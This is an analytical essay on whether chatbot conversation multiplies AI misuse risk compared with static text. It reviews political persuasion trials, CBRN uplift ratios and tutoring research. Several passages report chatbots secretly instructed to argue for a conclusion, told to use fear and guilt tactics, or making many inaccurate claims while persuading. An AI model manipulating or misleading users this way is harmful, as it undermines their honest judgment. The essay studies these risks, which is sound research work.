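# Interactivity as a risk multiplier in AI misuse

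## What interactivity means and how to measure its effect

AI misuse is the use of an AI system to harm other people or the user. Much of the research on it concerns chatbots, which are programs built on large language models that answer typed messages in ordinary prose. The usual worry is that a chatbot might write propaganda, a scam letter, or instructions for a weapon. Libraries and websites already hold a good deal of such material, but readers cannot ask it questions and get answers.

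Suppose one person reads a pamphlet arguing that violence against some group is justified. Another spends an hour discussing the same argument with a chatbot, raising doubts, getting answers, and returning to the point that bothers her most. If she ends up closer to violence than the pamphlet's reader, safety testers need to know how much of the difference comes from the discussion itself, because many of their tests score a single reply to a single prompt. The discussion could also make no difference or reduce the risk, since a chatbot that pushes back may dissuade someone the pamphlet would have persuaded.

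### Replies that depend on earlier messages

Communication researchers argued over what "interactivity" means long before chatbots were common. Some treat it as a property of the medium, so that a telephone has more of it than a newspaper. Sheizaf Rafaeli, of the University of Haifa, treats it as a property of the messages. *How interactive is a semantic network?*, by Kent and Rafaeli, quotes the definition he wrote with Sudweeks, which depends on how far "later messages recount the relatedness of earlier messages". In this sense, an exchange is interactive when a reply draws on several earlier messages and how they fit together, as when someone points out that you dismissed the government's figures ten minutes ago and are now relying on them. Two people who send each other unrelated letters have only two-way communication, and a phone menu that responds to the last key pressed is only reactive.

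Nothing in that definition requires a computer, a point Rafaeli and Ariel make in *Assessing interactivity in computer-mediated research*. A chat window does not guarantee interactivity either. Sundar, Bellur and colleagues, in *Theoretical Importance of Contingency in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave 110 people one of five versions of a film search site. Three versions displayed the user's own search history in more or less detail, and two added a live chat, presented as either a machine or a human. Displaying the history strengthened people's sense that the site was responding to what they had done. They rated the chat as more interactive, yet it did not appreciably raise that sense, or their engagement. The experiment predates today's language models, which are far better at picking up earlier threads, so the null result may not carry over. It is still a good reason to define interactivity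 by content: the degree to which each reply depends on what the user has said so far. (One user message and the reply to it make a turn.)

A chatbot's interactivity combines several abilities that can exist separately. The most familiar is replying to objections. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample conversation in which a participant objected to cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants because people should follow the legal route. The chatbot answered that many of these students have no legal route to follow. A pamphlet can also answer that objection, but every reader then has to read the answer, whether or not they share the objection.

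In practical tasks, a chatbot can help diagnose errors. The user describes what went wrong and the chatbot works out which step failed, whereas a manual leaves this to the reader. Personalization means fitting examples, tone and arguments to what the user has disclosed. It doesn't strictly need a conversation, since a campaign can use a database to write different letters to different kinds of voter, so an experimenter can vary personalization separately from conversation.

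Memory across sessions lets a reply depend on something the user mentioned weeks ago. Unlimited duration does not itself make replies depend on what the user says, but it belongs on the list because it gives the other abilities more time to have an effect. Each additional turn is another chance to answer an objection and for a safeguard (any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help) to fail.

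Different harms depend on different abilities. A romance scam requires memory and time, while fixing a botched laboratory procedure requires the ability to spot the mistake, so an experiment on political argument is weak evidence about either.

### The multiplier and its baseline

The obvious way to put a number on all this is a ratio:

multiplier = effect of the conversation ÷ effect of the static baseline

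Researchers compare the conversation with a static baseline, which is fixed material such as a text or a set of web pages. A multiplier of 1 means interactivity adds nothing, and a value below 1 means the conversation has less effect than the baseline.

Ratios already appear in research on uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise use. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, collects several from earlier trials: 2.53 for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, 1.70 for its smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 4.16 for the accuracy of novices on computer-based biology tasks. These ratios are not multipliers in the sense above, because the AI group in an uplift trial gets both the model's knowledge and the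 chance to converse with it, and the ratio cannot separate the effects of the two.

The measured effect of interactivity depends on the baseline used for comparison. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued for such comparisons with a framework for marginal risk, the risk that a new technology adds to what existing technology already allows. For example, a language model used for search should be compared with ordinary web search (*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, 2024). According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

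Comparing a chatbot with no persuasion at all shows its effect but not how much interactivity multiplies that effect, which requires dividing by the effect of a non-interactive message. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot moved support for an immigration policy by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, relative to a video on an unrelated subject. A three-minute video of a teacher making the case moved it by 0.349 points, so the chatbot's effect was 1.04 times as large.

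Some control groups make it impossible to measure the effect of interactivity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a persuasive chat raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study, but the control group also chatted with an AI, on a neutral topic. This design is good for showing that the persuasion worked, but it can't show whether a leaflet would have worked as well.

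*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a set of nine studies with 10,101 participants, comes closer to isolating the effect of interactivity, because its control group made decisions using static information cards. But the model that the other participants talked to had a covert goal. Unless the cards were slanted toward the same goal, the difference between the groups combines the effect of conversation with the effect of the goal.

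Evaluations of weapons-related tasks usually use internet access as the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such evaluations, warns that search engines now have AI built in, so a control group with "only" web access may be getting AI help. That would push a measured ratio towards 1 even if the chatbot were as useful as before.

Comparing models with human persuaders measures how interactivity changes the gap between them, rather than how much it adds to a model's persuasiveness. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled experiments of this kind and found no significant difference in that gap between eight conditions with one-shot messages and four with interactive exchanges. Interactivity could still have a multiplier above 1, because humans may also gain from conversation. If both gain equally, the gap stays the same, however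 much more persuasive conversation is than one-shot text.

### Points, standard deviations and odds

The same data can also give different ratios, depending on the unit in which a study reports its results. Suppose 10% of people sign a petition if left alone, 20% sign after reading a text, and 30% sign after a chat. The chat beats the text by 10 percentage points. Compared with leaving people alone, the text raises signing by 10 points and the chat by 20, so the multiplier is 2. Dividing the raw shares, 30% by 20%, gives 1.5. The odds ratio, which compares signers per non-signer in each group, is 30/70 divided by 20/80, or about 1.71.

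Researchers often make results from different scales roughly comparable by dividing each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, a shift of 5 points is an effect size of 0.2. The multiplier does not change if both effects are divided by the same standard deviation.

A multiplier can make a small gain sound alarming when the baseline effect is weak. If a text moves opinion by 0.5 points on a 100-point scale and a chat moves it by 3.5, the multiplier is 7, but the gain is only three points. Studies should always report the two effects alongside the multiplier.

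Small samples also make the effect hard to measure. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) assigned 50 people to each condition. Participants changed 19.2% of their answers after chatting with a bot and 18.4% after reading a paragraph that a bot had written. The 99.9% confidence intervals (ranges of values compatible with the data at a very strict standard) run from about 1% to 37% for the chat and from near zero to 36% for the paragraph. The study also had no untreated control group, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed anyway. The result is compatible with a multiplier of 1 and with many other values.

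### Time, content and choice

Conversations differ from texts in ways that have nothing to do with interactivity, and three of these differences, or confounds, turn up constantly.

Time can confound comparisons between chatbots and static material. Someone who spends an hour with a chatbot thinks about the subject for longer than someone who spends ten minutes with a pamphlet. This problem tends to be milder in experiments because their conversations are short. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the median chat had four messages from the participant and five from the chatbot, which wrote 258 words in all. That makes the comparison with a three-minute video reasonably fair, but the experiment provides little evidence about the hour-long discussions that people worry about.

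Content is probably the more serious confound. A chatbot that replies five times will usually present more facts than a single paragraph, and additional facts may be persuasive in any format. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that the training and prompting methods that made chatbots more persuasive worked by making them give more information. The remedy is a content-matched comparison, in which the conversation and the text contain the same facts and arguments.

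Comparing a conversation with a text that contains the same facts can understate the contribution of interactivity. The facts that come up in a conversation depend on what the user asked, and picking the right facts for that user is part of what interactivity does. A content-matched text already includes the results of some of that selection. An unmatched comparison, however, can overstate the contribution of interactivity.

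Finally, people choose whether to have a conversation. Someone who spends an evening asking a chatbot about explosives was presumably already interested in them, so comparing him with a casual reader of an encyclopedia would attribute to the chatbot a difference that existed before the chat. A randomized trial deals with this by assigning people to the chat or the text by chance, so that in a large enough sample both groups start with similar opinions and motives.

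Trials of AI also have weaknesses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists control participants using AI without permission and developers updating the model partway through. Even a flawless trial estimates the average effect on its participants, most of whom would never have started the kind of conversation being studied. When the harm falls on a small group who seek out such conversations, that average may be the wrong measure.

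### A worked example

In this invented example, a short text moves readers' opinion 6 points on a 100-point scale, and a chat on the same subject moves it 9. The multiplier is 9/6, or 1.5, and a headline writer would report that conversation is 50% more persuasive.

Now the experimenters write a longer text, with all the facts that the chatbot used, and it moves opinion 8 points. Measured against this text the chat scores 9/8, or about 1.13. The original ratio splits neatly into two factors:

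9/6 = 8/6 × 9/8, or 1.5 ≈ 1.33 × 1.13

The factor of 1.33 comes from the extra length and content, which a carefully written pamphlet could also provide. Interaction itself accounts for the factor of 1.13. Two of the three extra points come from the fuller text and one from the exchange. If part of the skill lay in choosing which facts to raise, the true factor for interactivity is somewhat above 1.13, though in this example it cannot exceed 1.5.

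### Effect per person and reach

These effects are all per person. Suppose a million people read the short text and ten thousand have the chat. The text produces 6 million points of opinion change and the chats produce 90,000, so the text has about 67 times the total effect despite being weaker per person. The chatbot would need about 667,000 conversations to match it.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one.

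Chen and colleagues had trouble recruiting people for political chats. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms, offering a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Across three recruitment methods, they estimated a cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional video advertising.

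The chatbot looks cheaper in that comparison, but the assumptions strongly favor it. The comparison assumes that a chat works as well in the real world as in the experiment, while an advertisement keeps only 1% of its experimental effect, the lowest guess among the 12 experts surveyed. With the median guess of 14%, the same calculation gives a cost of about $7 per voter persuaded by advertising.

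That obstacle applies much less to general-purpose chatbots than to campaigns that have to lure strangers into a chat. People already open these chatbots every day by choice, so a small effect per conversation could reach a very large public. Adding up effects across people also doesn't make sense for every harm. Small changes of opinion across a million readers may swing an election, but the risk of people building weapons is better measured by how many get far enough to succeed.

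## Whether conversation persuades more than a written message

Several research teams have directly compared how much chatbots and written messages change political opinions. They asked some people to discuss an issue with a chatbot and others to read a text, and measured opinions before and after. Two large sets of experiments found that the chatbot usually persuaded more, but three smaller trials found no clear difference.

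### Answering the reader's own doubt

For example, a user might tell a chatbot that a proposed tax on fatty food would hit poor families hardest. The chatbot might answer with figures on who buys what and an idea for spending the revenue. If the user then objects that people will just eat something else unhealthy, the chatbot can address that too. After five or six turns, she will have read many facts, nearly all of them about concerns she raised herself.

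A chatbot can answer whichever objection the user types, whereas someone writing a leaflet has to guess which objections readers hold. Suppose there are five equally common objections, each reader holds one of them, and a 200-word message has room to answer two properly. Three in five readers would then finish the message without a proper answer to their objection.

So a conversation could win by delivering more facts or by delivering better-chosen ones, and only the second kind of gain depends on interactivity.

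The elaboration likelihood model, an influential psychological theory of persuasion, also suggests that conversation should persuade more than a written message. According to the theory, people who think hard about an argument change their minds more, and for longer, than people who take it in passively. Having to reply should make people think. But as Argyle, Busby and colleagues point out in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), people who disagree may spend the extra thought on counterarguments, which can shrink or even reverse the effect.

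### A chat against a 200-word message

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest direct test, three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Most participants chatted with a model that tried to persuade them of a position. Some instead read a 200-word message with the same aim, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after.

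Chatting with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further than reading a message it wrote, a gain of 41%. With GPT-4.5, the gain was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that each message moved opinion by about 7 points and each chat by a little over 10. The samples were large enough that chance is very unlikely to explain the differences.

Hackenburg and colleagues used the same model to write the text and hold the chats, and their GPT-4.5 comparison left out chats in which a second model had picked the most persuasive of several draft replies. But the chats and texts still differed in time and content. Participants had to complete two turns and could continue to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes, whereas a 200-word message takes about a minute to read. The team calls its result conclusive, and it probably is as a comparison of a nine-minute chat with a one-minute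 text, but it leaves open how much of the gain a nine-minute text would have matched.

At a follow-up a month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of chatting with GPT-4o remained. This effect was measured against people who had no persuasive conversation, so chatting's advantage over the written message may have grown or vanished by then.

### A chat against slanted information cards

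*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports nine studies in the UK, the US and India. Participants formed a view on a public policy, on how to split an investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or on which of two invented health supplements they preferred. About a third of them turned over six information cards. The rest talked for at least five turns with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly instructed to argue for one conclusion. One version of the model was also told not to deceive anyone or make up facts, while another was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt.

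Like the chatbot, the cards leaned toward one conclusion, so the experiments compared two biased sources. But the cards were short and the model could draw on anything it knew, so the two sources did not have the same content.

The table shows the share of participants whose opinion strengthened (moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale) or flipped (crossed the midpoint). These shares were calculated from the researchers' counts.

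| Subject and change | Cards | Chat, told not to deceive | Chat, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Conversation did best in finance. The researchers report an odds ratio of 4.76 for strengthened opinions there, but the raw shares, 49% against 17%, differ by a little under threefold. One explanation they offer is that people could ask about the technical details of the two funds, which the cards did not allow. None of these figures is strictly a multiplier, because every group received information.

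In health, the model instructed not to deceive did worse than the cards. Half of its users strengthened their opinion, compared with 58% of card readers (odds ratio 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). It also flipped slightly fewer opinions, though that difference could be due to chance. The manipulative version flipped more opinions than the cards but was no better at strengthening them.

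Two things seem to have hurt the chatbot's results in health. First, its static baseline was stronger, since the health cards took the form of reviews from other users and persuaded more people than the policy or finance cards did. Second, the chatbot itself was worse. Users of the version told not to deceive rated its knowledge at 2.78 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy, and found it more repetitive. The researchers suspect that safety training on medical subjects made the model stick closely to the facts in its instructions. If so, the safeguard made the chatbot less persuasive by making it duller to talk to, but did not affect the written cards.

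Manipulative tactics do not explain why the chatbot was more persuasive in politics. The version instructed to use them did so in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the version without those instructions, yet the two changed opinions on policy about equally often.

### Three trials with no clear gain

In May 2024 Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in the US, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 tried to move participants away from their starting views. One group read a generic message, and a second read a message tailored to details such as their age, religion and party. A third group argued with the model for six turns. A fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model offered no arguments and tried to draw out the person's own reasons for changing position. Control groups read or chatted about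 board games.

The treatments typically moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, and the generic message did about as well as the six-turn argument. The interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on views of immigration. The researchers had predicted that effects would increase from the generic message to the interview.

GPT-4 knew the participant's background during the six-turn argument, so the cleanest test of interactivity compares that argument with the tailored message. The two were also about equally persuasive. The team had a model summarize the core argument of every message and chat in one sentence, and the summaries largely overlapped across formats. This suggests that people saw much the same argument in each format, although a one-sentence summary can't show how many facts supported it.

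*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) came closer to comparing conversation and text with the same content. The trial aimed to move people toward the middle of a seven-point scale on immigration. In it, 287 people chatted with GPT-4o, 283 chatted with another participant who could earn a dollar by persuading them, and 277 read a text. The chatbot, the human persuaders and the text all had the same list of arguments.

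On average, all three groups moved closer to the midpoint, and no group differed significantly from another. Readers moved the most, while the change among people who talked to a human was too small to distinguish from chance. This experiment had no untreated group, and Walter excluded anyone who began at the midpoint, so careless second answers alone could have brought the average closer to it. His figures can therefore be used to rank the three formats, but not to calculate a multiplier.

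The content was also less closely matched than it sounds, since readers saw all ten arguments, while a typical conversation with the chatbot used four of them and added one from outside the list. The data fit two explanations. The text may have persuaded about as well as the chatbot only because it contained more material, in which case the chatbot made better use of each argument. Or six minutes of chat may just be a slower way to deliver what a page can deliver at once.

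Havin and Kleinman ran their study in Hebrew on the messaging service Telegram. Participants either discussed five policy questions with a GPT-4 bot for as long as they liked or read one paragraph by the bot on each question. As noted earlier, the chats and paragraphs had nearly identical results. Other groups talked with a person or read paragraphs written by people, and those results were also close, with 23.6% of answers changing after a live exchange and 21.2% after reading.

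The confidence intervals in that study are wider than necessary, because their width matches a calculation with one answer per person, and each person gave five. But even treating all 250 answers in each bot group as independent, which overstates the precision, the gap between chat and paragraph could be anywhere from about 6 points in favor of the paragraph to 8 in favor of the chat. A bigger problem is that the headline figure counts every changed answer, whichever way it moved. After live exchanges, people mostly changed their answers when their partner had disagreed with them, as expected if they were responding to what their partner said. After reading the bot's paragraphs, some people changed an answer that the bot had agreed with. Some of the 18.4% may therefore reflect wavering rather than persuasion, in which case the raw totals hide a real advantage for the chat.

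### Could the smaller trials have missed a gain?

The results of Argyle and colleagues conflict with those of Hackenburg and colleagues less than they appear to. If a written message moves opinion by 2.5 points, a gain of 41% to 52% adds only 1.0 to 1.3 points. If the message moves opinion by 4 points, the same gain adds 1.6 to 2.1. Argyle's team designed their experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more, and a later calculation put the limit nearer 1.5. Most of the range of added effects falls below 2 points, and a good part of it falls below 1.5.

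Their experiments would very probably have detected a gain of 3 points, so they are evidence against one that large. The two teams therefore disagree about how many points conversation adds, but it is much less clear that they disagree about the ratio between its effect and that of a written message. Both conversations and written messages were less persuasive in the American studies, which may be because the model was older or because Americans had already made up their minds on the two issues chosen. Low statistical power explains only why a gain might go undetected. If the true multiplier were 1.5, conversations should still have come out ahead more often than not, and in some comparisons the written messages did slightly better.

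The same defense is weaker for Walter's trial. After adjustment for where people started, both chat groups finished about 0.13 scale points further from the middle than the readers, a borderline statistically significant difference. The adjustment is not ideal because it also includes how much people said they had learned, which the format itself may have affected. But the estimate favors the text, so if conversation did have an advantage, chance would have to have reversed the result.

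Another explanation is that the trials measured different things. The clearest gains appeared where the chatbot could say much more than the static text, which was a 200-word message or half a dozen short cards. The gains disappeared where the text made the same case as the chat. I would expect this pattern if most of the advantage came from content and time, as in the worked example of the previous section. But it comes from a handful of studies that also differ in country, model, issue and sample size, so I would not put much weight on it alone. A trial as large as Hackenburg's, with a text as full as the chats, would resolve much of the uncertainty.

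*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, from December 2025, compares the AI's lead over human persuaders. That lead can stay the same however much conversation adds for both, so the paper doesn't settle whether conversation persuades more than a written message.

The study's data are also limited. The test that found no significant difference between formats used eight one-shot conditions and four interactive ones, but the study's table lists seven and five. Every experiment with the older GPT-3 family used one-shot messages and every experiment with Anthropic's Claude used conversation, so only GPT-4 appears in both formats. When the researchers controlled for model and subject together, interactive formats were much more persuasive. However, that analysis estimates six parameters from twelve results, and the researchers warn that it may be fitting noise.

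### Facts, tailoring and feeling heard

Chatbots that respond most closely to what a person says have not been the most persuasive, which counts against the idea that conversation persuades by answering a person's own doubts. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models one of eight sets of instructions at random. Telling a model to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. "Deep canvassing", in which the model draws out the user's views before arguing, did worse than the plain instruction. In Argyle's experiments, the weakest treatment was the motivational interview, which depended most on what the user said.

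When Walter asked people directly, those who had talked to the chatbot reported more enjoyment than those who had read the text, and felt that it dealt better with their individual concerns. Neither feeling predicted a change of opinion once he accounted for how much people had learned, how far they had reinterpreted what they already knew, and how much they trusted the source, though the result for individual concerns only just missed significance. Walter measured these feelings after the conversation, so the results can show only an association.

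There is better evidence that facts persuade. Across Hackenburg's eight sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions.

That slope also gives a rough test of whether the number of facts alone could explain chat's advantage over text. The average chat contained 5.6 claims, which at 0.30 points each would add about 1.7 points. That is less than the gains of 2.94 and 3.60, even if the written message contained no claims at all. The calculation is imperfect because some newer models made far more claims than average when told to, and instructions that add facts probably change other things as well. It still suggests that something besides the number of facts contributed, possibly better-chosen facts or the eight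 extra minutes spent on the subject.

In Walter's chats, by contrast, each extra argument from the AI was associated with less movement toward the middle. He takes this as a sign that the chatbot argued too much while adding little new. Another possible explanation is that stubborn users drew more arguments out of it. Hackenburg's team assigned the instructions at random, so their figures are less prone to this problem.

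Telling the model about the user beforehand makes it very little more persuasive. Hackenburg's team tried this in three ways, from pasting the person's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions to training models on profiles with age, party and ideology. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method reached a full point. Argyle's tailored message did no better than the generic one. These results suggest that a campaign would gain little from giving a chatbot a large voter database. They do not rule out a benefit from tailoring within the conversation, because Hackenburg's chatbots could read everything the user typed whether or not they had a profile.

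The facts a chatbot uses to persuade need not be true. When Hackenburg's team told a newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions, chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, and about 30% were inaccurate. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion, though, since telling a model to fabricate information produced more false claims but no more opinion change. A propagandist who wants a large volume of claims gets errors as a by-product, and other people can check and rebut those errors more easily in a fixed text than in a conversation.

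### From opinions to actions

Many of the harms at issue require people to act, which a 100-point opinion scale does not measure. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) covers 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the petition experiments, a signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The persuasive chats lasted about five turns and seven minutes. They raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and by 19.7 points in the second, which used new participants and new persuasion strategies.

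Neither study included a written message for comparison, but the results give some evidence about how the persuasion worked. Telling the model to supply information about the issue was among the best strategies for improving people's opinion of a petition but the worst of eight at getting them to sign it, with an effect of 16.2 points. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among emotion, concrete planning, small commitments and other techniques, reached 23.7 points. How much participants said they had learned closely tracked changes in their opinion but had no visible relation to whether they signed.

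The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most also did not get the most signatures. The correlation between opinion change and signatures was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. But if the lack of a relationship is real, we can infer almost nothing about the multiplier for action from the multipliers of 1.41 and 1.52 for opinion.

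Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A chatbot may therefore matter more for getting sympathizers to act than for changing minds. But signing a petition takes almost no effort, so this is weak evidence that a chatbot could get someone to do anything dangerous or expensive.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* again provides the best evidence on whether chat affects people's actions more than static material does. In its policy experiments, 34% of card readers were willing to sign a petition that matched their final view, compared with 39% and 40% of the two chat groups. In finance, 52% of card readers put bonus money into the strategy they had chosen, compared with 60% and 62% of the chat groups. The differences in donations to a political group were too uncertain to support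 a conclusion, and in health the chatbot made no detectable difference to either action. In the financial experiments, conversation therefore had a modest effect on what people did with their money, although it had roughly tripled the share whose opinions strengthened.

### People who never start the chat

All these experiments paid people to take part. Participants were fairly willing to talk once they had begun. Hackenburg's participants could have left after two turns with the same fee, but they stayed for seven on average. Getting people to begin is harder. When Chen and colleagues advertised political chats, hardly anyone took them up.

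A multiplier of 1.41 to 1.52 can make up for only a limited loss of audience. To match the total effect of a written message, the chatbot has to hold a conversation with at least 66% to 71% as many people as read the text. The comparison is with people who read the text because many people ignore leaflets and advertisements too. But reading takes a minute, while the conversations in Hackenburg's experiments took nine minutes and required people to write back.

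## Whether adaptive tutoring teaches more than reading

Some misuse depends more on skill than on opinion. Someone who wants to break into a company's network or carry out a difficult chemical procedure has to learn how. Education researchers have compared tutoring with lectures and books since the 1970s, and some of their experiments matched the content of the tutoring and the lectures or books more closely than the persuasion trials matched theirs. But the students were learning harmless subjects, mostly school mathematics and physics, and had no plan to use what they learned, so the results are only a rough guide to misuse.

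### How a tutor gets a learner unstuck

In tutoring, the learner attempts a step, the tutor infers the error from the attempt and gives a hint, and the learner tries again. *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) gives a physics example in which a light car and a heavy truck collide head-on, and the tutor asks which one experiences the greater force. One student doesn't think the car exerts any force on the truck. The tutor asks whether a car could ever dent a truck and, when the student doubts it, points out that a heavy enough car hitting a soft part could. If the car can dent the truck, it must exert a force on it, and the tutor can move on to Newton's third law, under which the two forces are equal.

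A textbook also states the third law, but a reader with the same mistaken belief may not notice that the sentence contradicts it. In ordinary classroom teaching, the teacher asks a question, a student answers, and the teacher says whether the answer was right. Tutors usually then work with the student to improve the answer. In 1995, Graesser and two co-authors suggested that this extra exchange explains why students learn more from tutoring than from classroom teaching.

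VanLehn (2012) classifies computer tutors by how much of a student's work they respond to. An answer-based tutor lets the student solve a problem on paper and responds only to the final answer. A step-based tutor responds to each line of working, such as an equation, and a substep-based tutor also asks about the reasoning behind the line. A manual with an answer key is close to an answer-based tutor. A chatbot can work at any of these levels, depending on how much of the work the user types in.

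### From two standard deviations to a plateau

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations. As Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* explains, that would take a student from the 50th to the 98th percentile. People still cite Bloom's figure in arguments about what AI tutors could achieve. But according to VanLehn (2008), Bloom compared human tutoring with classroom teaching, so even if his figure were right, it would not measure how a tutor compares with a book.

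VanLehn's 2011 review found much smaller effects. The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* reproduces his averages. Compared with no tutoring, human tutors raised scores by 0.79 standard deviations, step-based computer tutors by 0.76, and answer-based ones by 0.31. A gain of 0.79 would take the middle student to about the 79th percentile. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) reports an average gain of only about 0.3 standard deviations in more recent randomized trials of tutoring programs.

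On average, students learn much more from feedback on each step than from feedback on answers, but finer interaction, even with a live human tutor, adds almost nothing further. Researchers had widely expected learning to keep increasing as interaction became finer. In a talk the same year, *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (2011), VanLehn called this leveling off the interaction plateau (ITS are intelligent tutoring systems). If the plateau also holds for illicit skills, a chatbot would help mainly by identifying which step went wrong, and greater fluency would add little.

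### Dialogue against the same lesson in print

VanLehn and colleagues compared dialogue with reading in seven experiments, most of which matched the content of the two. University students wrote short essays answering questions like the one about the truck. Some then discussed their essay with a physics teacher or one of two computer tutors. Others read mini-lessons on every mistake students were likely to make on the question, and then corrected their essay. To write the mini-lessons, the team turned a computer tutor's dialogue into prose. For example, if the tutor asked which way gravity acted on a pumpkin, the mini-lesson stated that it acted downward.

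In the first experiment, 86 students who had taken college physics improved from 65% to 77% on a multiple-choice test. After adjustment for earlier scores, the readers finished at 79% and the three tutored groups at 76% to 78%. Students who received no instruction in a later experiment did not improve, so the gains can serve as estimates of the effect of instruction. Dividing the tutored groups' gains by the readers' gain gives multipliers of about 0.8 to 0.9. With roughly 20 students in each group, though, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences. The tutored students also needed two to three hours of work, compared with one hour for the readers.

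The results of all seven experiments depended on how well the material suited the students:

| Experiments | Students | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Had taken college physics | Mini-lessons at their level | No reliable difference |
| 2 | Had taken college physics | Textbook passages | Computer tutor beat the textbook |
| 4 | No college physics | Mini-lessons above their level | Human tutors beat the text |
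| 5 | No college physics | Shorter mini-lessons, still above their level | Human tutors beat the text only among weaker students |
| 6 and 7 | No college physics | Mini-lessons rewritten for beginners | Almost no difference |

The fourth experiment favored dialogue most clearly. Scores rose by 31 percentage points for students who could speak to a tutor, 21 for those with a tutor who typed, and 13 for those who read mini-lessons. Dividing each tutored group's gain by the readers' gain gives multipliers of about 2.4 and 1.6. These figures are probably too low because all three groups had read a ten-page introduction between the two tests. But the students with tutors worked for about two to two and a half times as long as the readers, so time may explain part of their advantage.

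In the fifth experiment, the four groups learned about the same amount overall. Among students who scored in the lower half on the first test, those with a human tutor finished at 62% and the readers at 46%. That comparison includes only nine tutored students and eleven readers, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the fourth experiment. When the team rewrote the material for beginners, the advantage of dialogue largely disappeared. Students who only read the new text, without writing any essays, did about as well as those who worked with a computer tutor.

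VanLehn and colleagues explain the pattern with an idea from developmental psychology, the zone of proximal development, which is the range of problems that a learner can solve with help but not alone. A tutor adds nothing when the text is within the learner's reach, but can add a great deal when she gets stuck on a step that the text does not resolve. Readers of the mini-lessons were expected to know, for instance, how to treat horizontal and vertical motion separately. A student who had never done so could get lost at that step, and rereading the page would not have helped her.

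The human tutors could simply have supplied the missing information. The team considers this possibility and also suggests that tutored students may have paid closer attention, or learned more from having to produce each step themselves. The first explanation has some support, because only human tutors clearly beat the mini-lessons, and the experimenters could not fully control what those tutors said. The computer tutors, which followed a script, beat the mini-lessons on only one test, a fill-in-the-blanks exercise. But the human tutors knew what information to supply only because students showed them where they were stuck. Today's chatbots can also give explanations that no one scripted, so the human tutors' results may be the better guide to what chatbots can do.

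The second experiment shows how much the measured benefit of interactivity depends on the static text used for comparison. One of the computer tutors that had tied with the mini-lessons beat passages from a standard physics textbook by about one standard deviation. The textbook readers learned nothing measurable. Their text was less coherent and gave more space to introducing principles than to applying them, and they did not have to answer any questions as they read. Taken separately, the two experiments would lead to opposite conclusions about whether interactivity helps.

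For misuse, the right baseline is the material already in print. A chatbot may add little if a clear guide at the learner's level exists. It could add a lot if the only sources are papers written for specialists, because a beginner is then in the same position as the students in the fourth experiment.

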